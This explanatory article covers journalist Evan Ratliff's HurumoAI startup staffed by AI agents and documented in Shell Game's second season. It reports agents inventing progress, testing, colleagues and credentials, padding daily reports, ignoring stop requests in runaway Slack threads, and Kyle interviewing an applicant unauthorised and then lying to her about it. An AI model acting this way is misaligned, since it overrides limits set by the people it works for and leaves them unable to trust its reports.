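# HurumoAI: the startup Evan Ratliff staffed with AI agents for Shell Game, season two

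## Ratliff founds a company with two AI co-founders

HurumoAI is a technology startup that the American journalist Evan Ratliff founded in June 2025. His two co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, were AI agents, as were the three employees who joined them. Ratliff recorded the company's calls and meetings and told its story in the second season of his podcast *Shell Game*, which ran for eight episodes from 12 November 2025 to 21 January 2026. The company was real and built a working product, but it was also a test. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff said he wanted to find out whether he could build a company whose founders and staff were nearly all AI agents, and what working there would feel like.

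An AI agent is a program built on a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT mostly answers one message at a time, while an agent takes a goal, then plans and carries out the steps without a new instruction for each one. Ratliff's example, in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, is buying a plane ticket. The user supplies the destination, the dates and a credit card number, and the agent does the booking. Someone first has to connect the language model to a browser and a payment form. Without those connections, the program can still talk fluently about booking tickets but can't book them, a problem Ratliff ran into almost at once.

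### The one-person company

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has predicted that AI will make possible a one-person "unicorn", a startup worth at least a billion dollars. Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported the remark from an interview with Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian, in which Altman described a betting pool among his fellow tech executives on the year the first such company would appear. Very small companies had already reached that value. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. Most of the people Confino interviewed thought a one-person unicorn was a matter of time, though some doubted that the company would have only one person. James Currier, a venture capitalist, preferred a company of three, because people who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions. Dan Sutera, who co-founded a website-design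 startup, expected some founders to qualify only technically, by using contractors in place of employees.

The record since then is mixed. In the same month that Ratliff started HurumoAI, the website company Wix paid $80 million for Base44, a tool for making software by describing it to a chatbot. Maor Shlomo had built Base44 in four months without a staff. He used agents to sort user feedback, flag design problems and test the code, according to *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026). He sold partly because he lacked the marketing expertise to grow the company further. In April 2026 the *New York Times* profiled Medvi, a telehealth seller of weight-loss drugs, as the prediction come true, and Altman told the paper that he had won his bet. Medvi is a weak case because it has two full-time employees, according to Drug Discovery and Development, and its headline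 figure of $1.8 billion is projected sales for 2026, not a valuation. Moneywise reported that the profile also left out a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration, a class action and allegations of deepfake images in Medvi's marketing.

Altman's prediction was about how much a company might be worth, but the firms selling agents in 2025 made a broader claim, that their products were "AI employees" who would work beside human staff or replace them. In the season's first episode, which the public-radio programme Radiolab rebroadcast as *Shell Game* (2025), Ratliff lists AI estate agents, recruiters, interior designers and security guards that were on sale. Nearly half the companies in that spring's class at Y Combinator, the startup incubator, were building products around agents. YouTube promoters promised viewers a million-dollar business without a single hire, and Ratliff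 also aimed for a million rather than a billion.

Ratliff told Masters of Scale that the founder of a one-person unicorn would probably be a programmer directing agents that mostly write code, much as Shlomo did. Ratliff instead wanted to see what agents would be like as partners he could bounce ideas off and make decisions with. HurumoAI is therefore a better test of the "AI employee" pitch than of Altman's bet.

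Ratliff had already co-founded one company, Atavist, in 2010. It began as a magazine for long-form stories and grew into a software platform where other people could publish theirs. Atavist raised a couple of million dollars from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. One investor told Ratliff that aiming for a valuation below a billion dollars was a waste of the investor's time. Ratliff was chief executive for seven years, which he calls the most stressful period of his life, and felt responsible for the livelihoods of everyone who worked there. The company eventually sold at a bargain price, and he swore never to start another. He was tempted back by the idea that AI agents would let him have a company without that responsibility.

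He also knew something about how agents behave from the first season of *Shell Game*, in 2024, for which he cloned his voice, connected the clone to ChatGPT and had it make phone calls in his place. Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024) played some of the calls. The clone rang customer service lines, chatted with scammers, attended therapy sessions and phoned Ratliff's colleagues. When a credit card company asked for an account number, the clone gave 123456789, and when that failed, 987654321. It falsely told a human therapist that an earlier therapist had noted a tendency to perfectionism. Most of the colleagues could tell that something was wrong with the caller, even if they did not immediately know what.

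### The first calls

Ratliff made Kyle on Retell AI, a platform for building call-centre agents, and chose a synthetic voice from the company ElevenLabs. In a voice agent, software turns the caller's speech into text, a language model composes a reply, and a voice generator turns the reply into speech, so the model handles only text. Ratliff gave the agent its identity as Kyle Law through a prompt, the written instructions that tell an agent who it is and what to do. In the first episode, he summarises the prompt as saying that Kyle was a serial entrepreneur who loved to "rise and grind". He later told Masters of Scale that he had written something about getting up at six and checking the markets, and that he doubted the prompt contained that phrase. Either way, a few lines were enough for Kyle to report a 5 a.m. workout and some time spent on market trends when asked about the weekend.

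Megan's prompt gave the agent only a technical background and a reputation in sales and marketing. Ten minutes after creating Megan, Ratliff called and asked about its background. According to Radiolab, Megan said it had spent eight years in tech, starting in product management at a mid-sized software company and moving into growth marketing, with a few side projects along the way. None of this had happened. An agent's statement of something that never happened is a fabrication, often called a hallucination. Megan produced this one because the model continues a conversation as someone who fits the prompt plausibly would, and someone with a technical background has a career to describe. When Ratliff then brought up Atavist, Megan correctly called it a digital publishing platform, a fact the model had presumably picked up in training, and said so in the same manner as it had given the invented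 details.

The company had no product yet, so the founders started with a name. The agents' first suggestions included Nexus and Sentinel Agents. Ratliff proposed borrowing from J. R. R. Tolkien, as the surveillance company Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril had done. Megan and Kyle both suggested Palantir. When Ratliff asked for names that no company was using, Kyle made up Eldrin, Nimbar and Thalor. Ratliff then searched the web himself and found "hurumo" in a fan-made dictionary of Elvish, where it means "imposter". Megan called the name brilliant.

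Soon afterwards Ratliff asked Megan whether the name still seemed right. Megan replied that DataSync had felt solid at first but might be too generic, although nobody had proposed that name. When Ratliff corrected the agent, it apologised for a "brain freeze" and then blamed the lapse on being spread too thin across other projects that did not exist.

A language model can draw on an earlier conversation only if some record of it is in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time. Consumer chatbots handle this for their users, up to a point, but the calling platform by default cleared everything when a call ended. Ratliff points out that this suits telemarketing, where an agent has little use for the previous call. Each time he called, Megan started from the prompt alone, and so answered a question about "the name" with a plausible one.

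Retell AI offered a partial remedy called a knowledge base, a document that the agent could consult during a call. Ratliff began copying the transcript of every meeting into it by hand, which was manageable for a few calls with two agents but soon became unwieldy. He also wanted the agents to talk to each other and to outsiders by phone, email and group chat, and each agent needed its own record of these conversations. The services did not share what they stored. Ratliff told Masters of Scale that an agent could recall an exchange on one platform but not on another.

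Memory alone would not have been enough, because the agents had no way to do office work. In one early call, Kyle offered to survey the market for AI agents, look for competitors and gaps, and write a concise report with charts. Ratliff agreed, but the report never came. Kyle could talk on the phone but had no tool for making a document. Ratliff says in the episode that the agents "just lied about it". That describes how it felt to be on the other end, but the exchange can be explained without an intention to deceive. A keen co-founder would offer to write a report at that point in the conversation, and the model produced that offer whether or not it could write one.

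Despite the promises of YouTube promoters, Ratliff found no single service that would give him agents able to remember and to act. He needed someone who could write code, and Maty Bohacek had emailed him a few months after the first season to offer help with AI or forensics. Bohacek was a Stanford undergraduate about to start his third year, though Ratliff took him for a doctoral student. He had been doing AI research since high school in Prague. He started after a deaf person he met at a developer conference wanted an app that would turn sign language on video into text, and he found that programming with fixed rules could not do it. Later, worried by pro-Russian deepfakes (convincing AI-made fakes) that his grandmother was receiving by email, he talked his way into a detection lab at the University of California, Berkeley, while still at school. In 2025 he published a method, developed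 with Hany Farid, for determining whether an image generator had trained on particular pictures.

Ratliff asked Bohacek to connect the separate platforms, give the agents a central memory, and find ways for them to communicate and carry out daily tasks. Bohacek hoped that one or two agents might eventually start things on their own while the humans watched, ready to step in if anything went rogue. Ratliff said he would rather see it go "absolutely insane", and Bohacek asked for his objection to be noted on the record.

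With the system Ratliff built on Lindy, a commercial platform, Megan could now remember the company's name. The system also saved details the agents had made up. Once Kyle had mentioned being a rise-and-grind type, the remark went into the record, and he would read it before the next conversation and repeat it. Ratliff thinks much of Kyle's personality accumulated this way.

### The dispute over personas

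Ratliff chose the rest of the persona (the name, voice, job and character given to an agent), and the third episode, Shell Game's *This is Law* (2025), is largely about his discomfort with doing so. He spent weeks on voices alone. In each test he erased a large part of Kyle's memory, tried a different voice and held a short interview. Kyle gave a different company history in almost every interview. He said, for example, that he had met Megan at a conference in San Francisco, or that the founders had raised $1.2 million from friends and family. He said "Hurumo" came from two Japanese concepts in one test and from a Swahili word in another. Ratliff settled on a voice for Kyle that ElevenLabs described as a young American adult with no discernible state accent.

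One of the Kyles in those tests had made him notice that his co-founder did not have to sound like a white American, and that no choice was neutral. He gives the example of Juniper, a ChatGPT voice that OpenAI altered slightly. Some users were angry because they thought it no longer sounded black, while others said they had disliked it because it had sounded black. He faced the same difficulty with HurumoAI. If it was a workplace, he had the chance to make its leadership more female and less white than a typical startup's, but filling it with women and people of colour looked much worse if it was a set of digital servants whose memories he could edit at will.

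When Ratliff needed a face for Kyle, he asked the agent its ethnicity. Kyle gave a vague answer about a diverse background. Ratliff pretended he needed the information for a form and pressed twice more. Kyle then said its father's side was Irish and German and its mother's side was Japanese and Filipino. Ratliff was struck by how quickly his own standards slipped when no human was listening.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, thought he had gone wrong earlier than that. She asked why he had named the agents at all when he could label each one by its skill. Her main argument is that people evolved to respond strongly to faces, and even to objects that look a little like faces, so a designer who gives software a voice, a gender and an identity triggers emotions even though "there's no one there". On her view, Ratliff was tricking himself as well as anyone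 else who dealt with the agents. She added that the choice of gender does harm, because many assistants are female owing to a perception that women are more submissive, and the models, trained on sexist and racist data, perpetuate those biases. She also suspected that constant access to an endlessly agreeable machine is unhealthy, because tired people under pressure will come to prefer it to friends and colleagues who sometimes disagree.

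Ratliff conceded most of this, including the part about being driven mad, but argued that the companies selling agents were already doing it. Ford had an AI employee called Jerry for car dealerships, and Lindy's founder, Flo Crivello, had given his own agent a woman's voice and the title of chief of staff. If people were going to work alongside such products, Ratliff wanted to test that pitch. When Véliz asked whether this was "conceding too much" and accepting the technology industry's story about itself, he answered, "Maybe so."

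The defence is reasonable but limited. Nobody can learn what it is like to have an AI colleague like Jerry by typing into a nameless text box, but that does not show that agents work better with a persona. The early calls suggest a drawback, since an agent labelled "market research" would have had less reason to invent a career or weekend activities. Henry Blodget, the co-founder of Business Insider, had meanwhile tried a similar experiment and abandoned it. He had created an AI newsroom with ChatGPT, complimented one of its invented staff on her looks, and been widely ridiculed after writing about it. He told Ratliff there was no reason to pretend that a group of humans was producing the articles or research.

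At the end of the interview, the show's producer, Sophie Bridges, asked Véliz whether Ratliff should stop, and she said yes. Ratliff had already worried that he might be hastening the future he was examining, and that the models were built on writing taken without permission, including his own. But he decided that walking away would leave the story to the companies that make these products, which felt to him like abdicating his role as a journalist. He promised to keep checking his conduct against Véliz's concerns and went back to work with Kyle and Megan.

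## Five AI employees and how they behaved on Slack

By June 2025 HurumoAI had five AI agents on staff. Kyle was chief executive and Megan was head of sales and marketing. Ratliff added Ash Roy as chief technology officer and head of product, Jennifer Nauro as head of human resources and "chief happiness officer", and Tyler as a junior sales associate. In *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), the second episode of Shell Game's second season, Ratliff admits that the company had no product for Tyler to sell and that he mostly wanted another accent. Because Tyler drew no salary, Ratliff kept the agent on anyway. Ratliff cast himself as the mostly silent co-founder, who would supply the big ideas and drop into meetings for updates.

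The first founders' meetings took place on Zoom, with Kyle and Megan dialling in by phone, and they barely worked. The agents received the call only as text, so they couldn't tell who was speaking. When Ratliff said something to Kyle, Kyle might think Megan had said it. Newer voice models that process sound directly were supposed to solve this, but they had been slow to spread beyond the big AI companies. Ratliff partly fixed the problem by making everyone, himself included, say their name before every remark.

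Even when the agents were told who was speaking, they talked over Ratliff. Kyle kept asking Megan for marketing news, and when Ratliff told it to stop, it interrupted him again to announce its name and promise not to interrupt. At one point Kyle mistook the repeated orders for a sign of a bad connection and offered to dial back in. Both agents ran on the same ChatGPT model with the same setting for how readily to interrupt, yet Kyle always seemed to be the one interrupting. Ratliff wondered whether Kyle was playing its role as a Silicon Valley chief executive a little too well or whether he was imagining the difference, and a few calls can't settle that. The simpler problem is that a voice agent built for calls with one customer responds to whatever it receives, so it replies even when told to be quiet.

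### How a message became a reply

Ratliff chose the Lindy platform to connect the agents to email and to Slack, a workplace messaging service, after a tech investor he knew posted about using Lindy to build agents that answered most of his email. Lindy also seemed less tied to particular jobs than rival platforms. It advertised an easy setup in its promotional videos, and Ratliff found the process "sort of easy" as long as Bohacek walked him through it.

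An agent on Lindy follows something like a flow chart and does nothing until an event, called a trigger, sets it to work. If Ratliff asks Kyle on Slack for a one-page business plan, for example, his message is the trigger.

Next, a prompt tells the agent to decide whether the message contains a question or implies that someone expects a response, and to stop if the message does neither. A language model makes this judgment without a fixed rule. According to Lindy's documentation page *Credit Optimization*, users write such conditions as ordinary sentences, and the model follows whichever path it finds "most true".

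If the agent goes on, it checks Kyle's memory for anything relevant. Then it acts, using only skills that someone has given it, such as searching the web, writing a document or looking at a calendar. It sends the reply, then adds a summary of the exchange to the memory.

In an early test, Kyle wrote the business plan as a Google Doc and sent Ratliff the link. Kyle also emailed him an update on the company. Ratliff asked for an animated GIF showing how hard Kyle was working, but didn't get one. He was still delighted, because a few weeks earlier Kyle could only promise to do such things.

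The full system was much messier than one flow chart. Each of the five agents had its own email, Slack and phone accounts, and the voices came from separate platforms. Bohacek planned a server that would run around the clock to handle the phone calls. He warned that workflows might share data without his or Ratliff's control, and that the agents might fill their memories with "insane amounts of data". If that happened, he planned to shut the system down and restore an earlier state.

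Ratliff later split the work between models to save money. He told Spencer Greenberg, in Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs* (2026), that a cheap model might decide whether an email needed an answer, while a more capable one searched the memory and wrote the reply.

### The memory documents

Each agent's memory was an ordinary Google Doc that listed its conversations and actions in chronological order. In February 2026, Ratliff guessed that Kyle's had reached about 300 pages.

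The loop that had reinforced Kyle's rise-and-grind talk also reinforced its invented background. When Ratliff asked Kyle on the phone about its background, Kyle said it had gone to Stanford and worked at two startups, one in financial technology. That answer went into the document, and each time Kyle repeated it, the summary added another entry.

Nothing in this loop checked whether a statement was true. The document recorded what an agent had said in the same form as what it had done, so the agent treated its own fabrications as fact. Outsiders could also add to the document. Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that if a stranger wrote to Kyle about a trip they had supposedly taken together, Kyle would agree and supply details of where they had eaten, and the trip would then enter Kyle's memory. Ratliff found this very hard to prevent. In the season's last episode, *Launch* (2026), he says he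 periodically removed falsehoods from what had become hundreds of pages.

An agent might also fail to find true entries in its memory. Neither Ratliff nor Bohacek could tell which parts of a long document an agent read, or whether it started at the top or the bottom. They had great difficulty forcing Kyle to consult particular passages. Ratliff thought an organised database would have worked better than one long chronological file. But Crivello told him that many of the agents Lindy used internally also kept their memories in a Google Doc. HurumoAI's agents each had a separate record, whereas Lindy has since launched a product that, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Lindy Teammate*, works within a company's Slack and accumulates the whole team's context.

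### The offsite

Once the agents were on Slack, Ratliff opened a channel for company business and another, called #social, for casual talk. One Monday in June he used his administrator's account to ask what everyone had done over the weekend.

Tyler said he had explored some hiking trails around the San Francisco Bay Area and, when Ratliff asked for a favourite, named Mount Tamalpais. Ash claimed to have hiked at Point Reyes. Nobody had told the agents that the company was in California, but AI startups usually are, and people there often say they spent the weekend hiking. Kyle said he had stayed in to work on software architecture, because "the technical debt doesn't hike itself away", and then suggested blocking out time for "outdoor debugging sessions". Tyler and Megan responded enthusiastically.

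Ratliff then joked that it sounded like an offsite (a staff planning trip) in the making, though he was the only member of the company who could have attended one.

The agents started planning the outing. Ash proposed a morning hike for brainstorming and a lunch with ocean views for strategy. Kyle suggested reviewing code at scenic overlooks. Tyler wanted a poll on dates, Ash offered to look into parking, and Kyle proposed a shared document that would sort the routes by difficulty. Ratliff thought a specific task might calm things down, so he asked Kyle for a spreadsheet of the options. Kyle promised a comprehensive one. When Ratliff asked again, Tyler also asked Kyle how the spreadsheet was coming. Ratliff reminded Tyler that junior employees shouldn't pester the chief executive, then pointed out that Kyle still hadn't produced the spreadsheet.

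Ratliff logged off to do other work. When he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages about the offsite, some of them several paragraphs long. When he asked them to stop, they replied to that too. One agent noted that the administrator had asked everyone to stop discussing the offsite. Jennifer acknowledged the request to pause until the spreadsheet was ready and offered to help with logistics.

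When the channel finally fell silent, Ratliff was relieved until he checked the Lindy account and found that the agents had used up the $30 of credit he had loaded onto it. Rock-Torcivia (2026) writes in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff shut the agents down, but by Ratliff's own account he had failed to, and "only running out of money" stopped them. His account is consistent with Lindy's policy of pausing a customer's agents when the credits run out.

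The main cause was that Ratliff had set every agent to start work on any incoming message, including messages from the other agents. With five agents in a channel, each agent's message could trigger the other four. If each of those four replied to more than a quarter of the messages it received, the average message would produce more than one reply, and the conversation would tend to grow. Ratliff's own messages reached all five agents, so telling them to stop was especially likely to set them off again.

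The agents also had no rule for when a conversation was over. The decision step could have ended it if enough of them had judged a reply unnecessary, but they were prompted to consider only whether a message implied a response. A friendly remark about hiking arguably does, and so does an instruction from the administrator. A person who reads "please stop discussing this" knows not to reply, but the agents' instructions did not cover that case, and a model trained to be helpful will tend to acknowledge the request.

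The missing spreadsheet was a separate fault, caused by Ratliff forgetting to give the agents the skill to make it. Kyle had written a document in the earlier test, but here it could only promise the spreadsheet, much as it had promised the market report on the phone. On its own, this fault would have led to a broken promise and perhaps a few reminders. But because of how the triggers were set up, the unfinished task gave the agents more to discuss.

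Lindy's *Slack*, a setup guide that was online in 2026, advises customers to filter triggers so that an agent does not respond to every message, and mentions excluding other bots. It is unclear whether the guide contained this advice in June 2025. A filter that ignored other agents would have prevented the runaway exchange, but also the conversations between colleagues that Ratliff wanted to see. He later used the prompts to tell agents to weigh in on a given conversation only once or twice, which would limit five agents to ten messages in total if they all obeyed.

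So the incident is better evidence of what happens when someone takes the idea of an AI colleague literally and gives the agents a general invitation to join in than of how an agent would behave in a carefully configured support channel. Ratliff saw the agents respond just as readily elsewhere. They spent credits on polite replies to spam and automated product updates, and sometimes answered their own messages without recognising them.

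The trip also came up after the Slack thread ended. In a recorded phone call at the end of the episode, Tyler tells Jennifer about helping to coordinate a team hike for the first weekend in July, and she recommends layers, a packable down jacket and a windbreaker. Most likely, the summaries had added the offsite to the memory documents, where it looked like any other company business.

### Meetings with a fixed number of turns

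After the offsite, Ratliff found that any meeting with more than two agents might end the same way. Bohacek's solution was to move the conversation off Slack and run it with a script on Ratliff's laptop.

Ratliff typed in a topic, the agents who should attend and the number of turns they could take. The script fetched each agent's memory from its Google Doc, then had the agents speak one at a time, in text, so none could talk over another. Ratliff could tell them to wrap up before the turns ran out, so that a meeting didn't end mid-idea. Afterwards the script summarised the meeting and added the summary to the memory documents.

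This addressed the causes of the runaway chat. The script chose who spoke next, so a message no longer set off replies from everyone who received it, and the meeting ended when the turns ran out, even if the agents had more to say. Ratliff liked the idea of a human workplace where the biggest talker had to stop after five turns. But the agents wasted many of their turns complimenting one another's ideas, or their own.

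Ratliff knew what the agents' compliments cost because Bohacek had the script add up the charges from the various services. A ten-minute meeting of four agents with eight turns cost 40 cents. If eight was the total for the meeting, that is 5 cents a turn. On Slack, more than 150 messages had used up $30 in credit, or less than 20 cents each, although some of the credit may have gone to earlier tests and decisions not to reply. The larger saving came from the cap on turns, which kept a meeting from running up a $30 bill while Ratliff was away from his desk.

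This control took away much of the independence that Ratliff had hoped to see. He had imagined dropping in on a company that ran itself, but the agents now met when he started a program, about a subject he had picked, for as long as he allowed.

### Temperature and the logo

The script's first real use was to design a logo. The agents had to agree on a prompt for an AI image generator. Their early ideas were clear and dull, such as a sleek, modern font to reflect the company's "forward thinking approach". Ratliff asked Bohacek how to make them more inventive, and Bohacek suggested raising the temperature, a number that sets how random a language model's word choices are.

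At each step, a model gives every possible next word a probability, then picks one by a weighted draw. The temperature changes the weights. At 1, the model uses the probabilities as it calculated them. A lower temperature makes the most likely words even more likely, and a higher one makes unlikely words more likely. The usual formula raises the ratio between two words' probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A word that is 1,000 times less likely than the top choice becomes about 3,400 times less likely at a temperature of 0.85, and only 100 times less likely at 1.5. Each such word is still unlikely to be picked, but there are thousands of them, and once the model picks one, it has to continue the sentence from there.

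Ratliff raised the temperature from 0.85 to 1.5, and the agents became incoherent in the next meeting. Megan started with quality and elegance and ended up at a "chicken soup author", while Ash spoke of "consulting lattice advancements". Ratliff enjoyed this, but it didn't help with a logo. The agents became coherent again when he lowered the temperature to about 1.1, where the same word would be roughly 530 times less likely than the most likely one.

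A higher temperature also makes fabrication more likely, which is a reason to keep it low in an agent that reports on finished work. But Bohacek pointed out that agents are supposed to make things up in a brainstorm. He said some researchers were now trying to induce hallucinations for that reason, after years of trying only to reduce them.

Even at 1.1 the proposals were odd. Jennifer suggested a human silhouette merging with a gear, and Ash suggested a futuristic letter H bridging a circuit and a human hand. It took about a dozen meetings, some back to back, before a proposal appealed to Ratliff. At 40 cents each, the meetings would have cost a little under $5. Megan suggested a stylised human brain with a chameleon hidden in its circuitry, since a chameleon's adaptability suited a company whose name meant "imposter". Kyle then proposed fusing a stylised brain with a circuit-patterned chameleon,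 as if the idea were new, and Megan called it a great concept. Ratliff put the resulting image on the company's website.

The agents often repeated one another. When Kyle joked on Slack about outdoor debugging, Tyler replied that the idea was very appealing and that the best solutions sometimes came away from the screen. Megan posted nearly the same reply moments later. Both agents used the same model at the same temperature, which Ratliff says made them "almost the same person". Only their prompts and memory documents could set them apart, and in June neither contained much. Given the same conversation, the model was likely to write much the same reply as Megan that it had written as Tyler.

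This matters for a company that hopes to use such agents as a team. When several copies of one model like an idea, their agreement may only show that the model tends to approve of what it has just read, so it may be weaker evidence for the idea than agreement among people with different experience. In the logo meetings, Ratliff was the only participant whose approval did not come from the model.

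## Making Sloth Surf and hiring a human

By midsummer 2025 the agents could email, phone and message one another, but HurumoAI still had no product. Ratliff ran repeated scripted meetings to come up with one, adjusting the temperature as he had for the logo. According to Shell Game, the agents suggested products that many companies already sold, such as a tool for sorting and summarising an inbox. Other ideas, like "Location Oracle", an app to predict how crowded a restaurant or park would be, would have been extremely hard to build. The agents also proposed an app that would study people's spending and invest their money automatically, which Ratliff thought could get him into trouble for investment fraud.

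Ratliff wondered whether the agents could brainstorm at all, since they shared a model. Bohacek told him that, according to research, copies of one model give more accurate answers when they have to talk and agree on a response. But Ratliff wanted original ideas, and greater accuracy wouldn't help with that. Bohacek then suggested giving the agents different models, such as a newer version of Claude for Megan and an older one for Tyler. Neither man wanted to choose which agent to make less intelligent, so Bohacek said he would assign the models at random.

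In the end the idea came from Ratliff. He looked for something people waste time on that an agent could do instead, and thought of the hours he lost to US soccer message boards when he should have been writing. He proposed an app that would procrastinate online for its users. It was partly a joke, but the agents responded as if it were serious. They named it Sloth Surf, and Megan immediately promised a marketing campaign, while Ash promised a development team.

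The agents kept trying to make the joke product practical. In Shell Game's *The Startup Chronicles* (2025), Bohacek suggests that post-training caused this. In post-training, which comes after a model has learned from a large body of text, people rank its responses by how helpful they are and developers use the rankings to adjust it. He thought the model struggled with a deliberately useless product because people tend to prefer practical, encouraging answers.

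### The app and its code

Sloth Surf users first pick a way to waste time. According to HurumoAI's launch press release, the choices include "Reddit roulette", celebrity gossip, sports news, long YouTube sessions and endless social media scrolling, and users who can't decide can ask to be surprised. They can also name a narrower subject. They then choose a duration, from 15 minutes to "there goes the afternoon", and enter an email address. An agent browses for them and emails a summary with links. Ratliff admitted to Scientific American that the links are a flaw, since users can click through and watch the videos anyway. The app allowed one session a day, partly to avoid encouraging procrastination and partly because users cost the company money.

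Ash wrote the first version of the app, with a good deal of help from Ratliff and Bohacek. Ratliff had already made the company's website by "vibe coding", or describing software to an AI and letting it write the code. He collected ideas from the agents in meetings, threw out the worst, and gave the rest to Cursor, a coding platform whose own agents built the site. Bohacek put it online. About a month later, Lindy added a coding skill for its agents, so Ratliff sent Ash specifications for Sloth Surf, along with technical instructions that came mostly from Bohacek. Ash produced the code in a couple of minutes. Ratliff then moved it into Cursor for testing and polishing, and Bohacek helped put the app online.

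Ash also made some sensible decisions about the product. In Shell Game's *Keep 'Em Coming* (2025), Kyle asks how the "procrastination avatar" is coming along, by which he means a cheeky sidekick called Kyle. Ash replies that the current version doesn't have one and that they should hear from users before adding features.

### Invented progress

Ratliff could check Ash's code by running it, but the agents' reports on their work were harder to verify. A couple of months in, he had grown tired of starting every task himself, so he created calendar invitations that triggered the agents to act and check in with each other, and they began calling one another and him.

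One day Ash rang Ratliff during lunch with a false update on Sloth Surf, under the impression that he had asked for one. Ash said that user testing had finished the previous Friday with very positive feedback, that someone called Alex had improved the app's performance on phones by 40 per cent in a day, that the back end was solid, and that Sarah would have marketing materials ready for review by Thursday. There had been no user testing, there was no back end yet, and neither Alex nor Sarah existed. When Ratliff objected, Ash admitted to having no current information about the project and promised to find some. Ash then emailed an apology for the damage to "our working relationship", though nothing in the prompt had told it to. Ratliff first called this guilt, then corrected himself to "performing guilt".

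The calendar had prompted Ash to report progress when there was little to report, and the model produced the sort of update a chief technology officer might give. Ratliff had tried telling the agents to state only facts that were in their memories. This didn't work, and couldn't have worked reliably, because the memory documents already contained inventions. Ash said the update came from a recent talk with Megan, and anything one agent made up in such a call could end up in both agents' records. Ratliff had to correct the records by hand. After Kyle's claim about the $1.2 million, for instance, he made a note to add that the company had raised nothing.

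Bohacek again pointed to post-training, which he said makes fabrication much more likely because people reward answers that sound helpful. Ratliff later told Scientific American he estimated that the agents made up about 10 per cent of what they said to him.

In Shell Game's *Winners Win* (2025), Ratliff explains that he had set Kyle to email him at 4 a.m. each day with a list of what it had done the day before. The reports looked good until he noticed that Kyle was moving items from earlier days onto the new list. Kyle also listed sending the summary as an accomplishment.

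### What the agents did when they could start things

HurumoAI's first marketing effort was a podcast, also called *The Startup Chronicles*, in which Kyle and Megan discussed building the company. They chose the name, but Ratliff had them call each other once a week for ten minutes, then added music and uploaded the recordings. Sophie Bridges had refused to edit a show with two AI hosts. The hosts gave startup advice fluently ("frustration plus persistence equals breakthrough") and mixed real events, such as Ash joining the company, with invented ones, such as Megan's old job at a financial technology firm.

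In the second episode, Kyle said the product's name while announcing that they would reveal it the following week. Megan warned the team on Slack without Ratliff asking her to. Kyle first replied "No worries at all, Megan", as though the slip had been hers. Hours later he took the blame and suggested using the slip for publicity. The others agreed, and soon they were all trying to schedule a call about it in another runaway thread. Another time, Ratliff had to pull over while driving with his children because more than 50 Slack messages had arrived.

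The agents also built their own LinkedIn profiles when Ratliff told them to. LinkedIn soon shut down Ash's, Tyler's and Megan's as bots, but left Kyle's up for the time being. On some other sites, anti-bot picture puzzles blocked the agents.

Kyle's most serious unprompted action came after HurumoAI advertised for a social media intern. A few applicants found the agents' addresses on the company website and wrote to them directly. Megan and Ash thanked them, and Ash asked Jennifer, who was handling the hiring, what to do next. But Kyle told one applicant on a Sunday afternoon that she was a great fit and arranged an interview for 11 a.m. on Monday. Ratliff found out later and decided to let it go ahead. At 9.30 on Sunday night, Kyle phoned her. When she asked whether the interview was still the next day, Kyle said it was, then began interviewing her anyway. The call cut off after 60 seconds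 because Ratliff had left a time limit on from an earlier test.

The applicant wrote to Kyle to ask whether it had authorised the call. She said she had not enjoyed the AI interview and hoped to speak to a human the next day. Kyle replied "That was not me", claimed not to know who would impersonate it, and promised her "a direct human conversation". It then told the whole company what had happened, and a horrified Ratliff ordered it to confess, apologise and cancel. He accepted the blame because he had created Kyle, posted the job and failed to foresee that applicants might find Kyle's email address, but he was still furious with Kyle. Lying to a job applicant who had asked a direct question was more serious than Ash's invented user testing, which had wasted part of a lunch.

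### Ratliff tries to replace his chief executive

Ratliff had already been losing faith in Kyle. He told the agent that it never took the initiative, and Kyle agreed and promised to be more proactive. The complaint was odd, since Kyle could not act without a trigger, and the call to the applicant gave little reason to want more initiative.

Ratliff booked Kyle and Megan, his AI co-founders, a session each with Keegan Walden, a friend who coaches startup founders and has a doctorate in clinical psychology. Kyle told Walden that it tended to be "reactive instead of proactive", the same words it had used with Ratliff. Walden concluded that Kyle had structural limitations that coaching could not overcome. Walden had already pointed out to Ratliff that he, unlike most founders in a dispute, could switch off or rewrite his co-founder. But Kyle and Megan each had more than 100 pages of memory by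 then, and Ratliff suspected that starting again would give him the same co-founders with less knowledge of the company.

Ratliff offered Megan the chief executive's job instead. Megan declined to discuss Kyle behind its back and ended the call, saying it had another meeting. Ratliff erased the conversation from Megan's memory and tried again more tactfully. This time Megan said it was better suited to marketing. On a three-way call, Megan claimed to be losing the connection and never called back. Ratliff had expected a model prone to flattery to accept whatever he proposed, and he wondered whether the female persona had made Megan deferential, as Véliz had warned. A simpler explanation is that Megan's prompt and memory described a head of marketing working with a chief executive called Kyle, and the model kept to those roles. Ratliff was still deciding what to do when LinkedIn closed Megan's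 account. The chief executive needed a profile to approach investors, so Kyle kept the job.

### Hiring Julia

Ratliff wanted an intern partly because the agents were bad at social media and partly because he wanted another human to experience working with them. He had Kyle seek legal advice first. One lawyer friend would not advise the company unless it hired him. Another, Ali Kazemi, the general counsel at Cursor, stressed that he was not giving formal advice, but said that no single federal law covered the matter and that the company should be as open as possible. The most relevant rule he knew of was New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that screen candidates with AI to notify them. Kyle kept interrupting with its own legal opinions. Kyle later told Megan that Kazemi was not licensed to advise on contracts and that it would handle them itself. Ratliff had another lawyer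 rewrite the important parts of the intern's agreement.

The advertisement offered $18 to $25 an hour for part-time work and disclosed that the company used AI to evaluate candidates. It drew 300 applications in less than 48 hours. LinkedIn's filters rejected everyone outside the United States, which left 180. Jennifer summarised their résumés in a spreadsheet, but because the law was uncertain, Ratliff himself chose about two dozen for interviews. Jennifer warned them by email that the company would record the interview for a possible podcast, and told most of them that the interviewer was an AI. Eleven agreed to go ahead.

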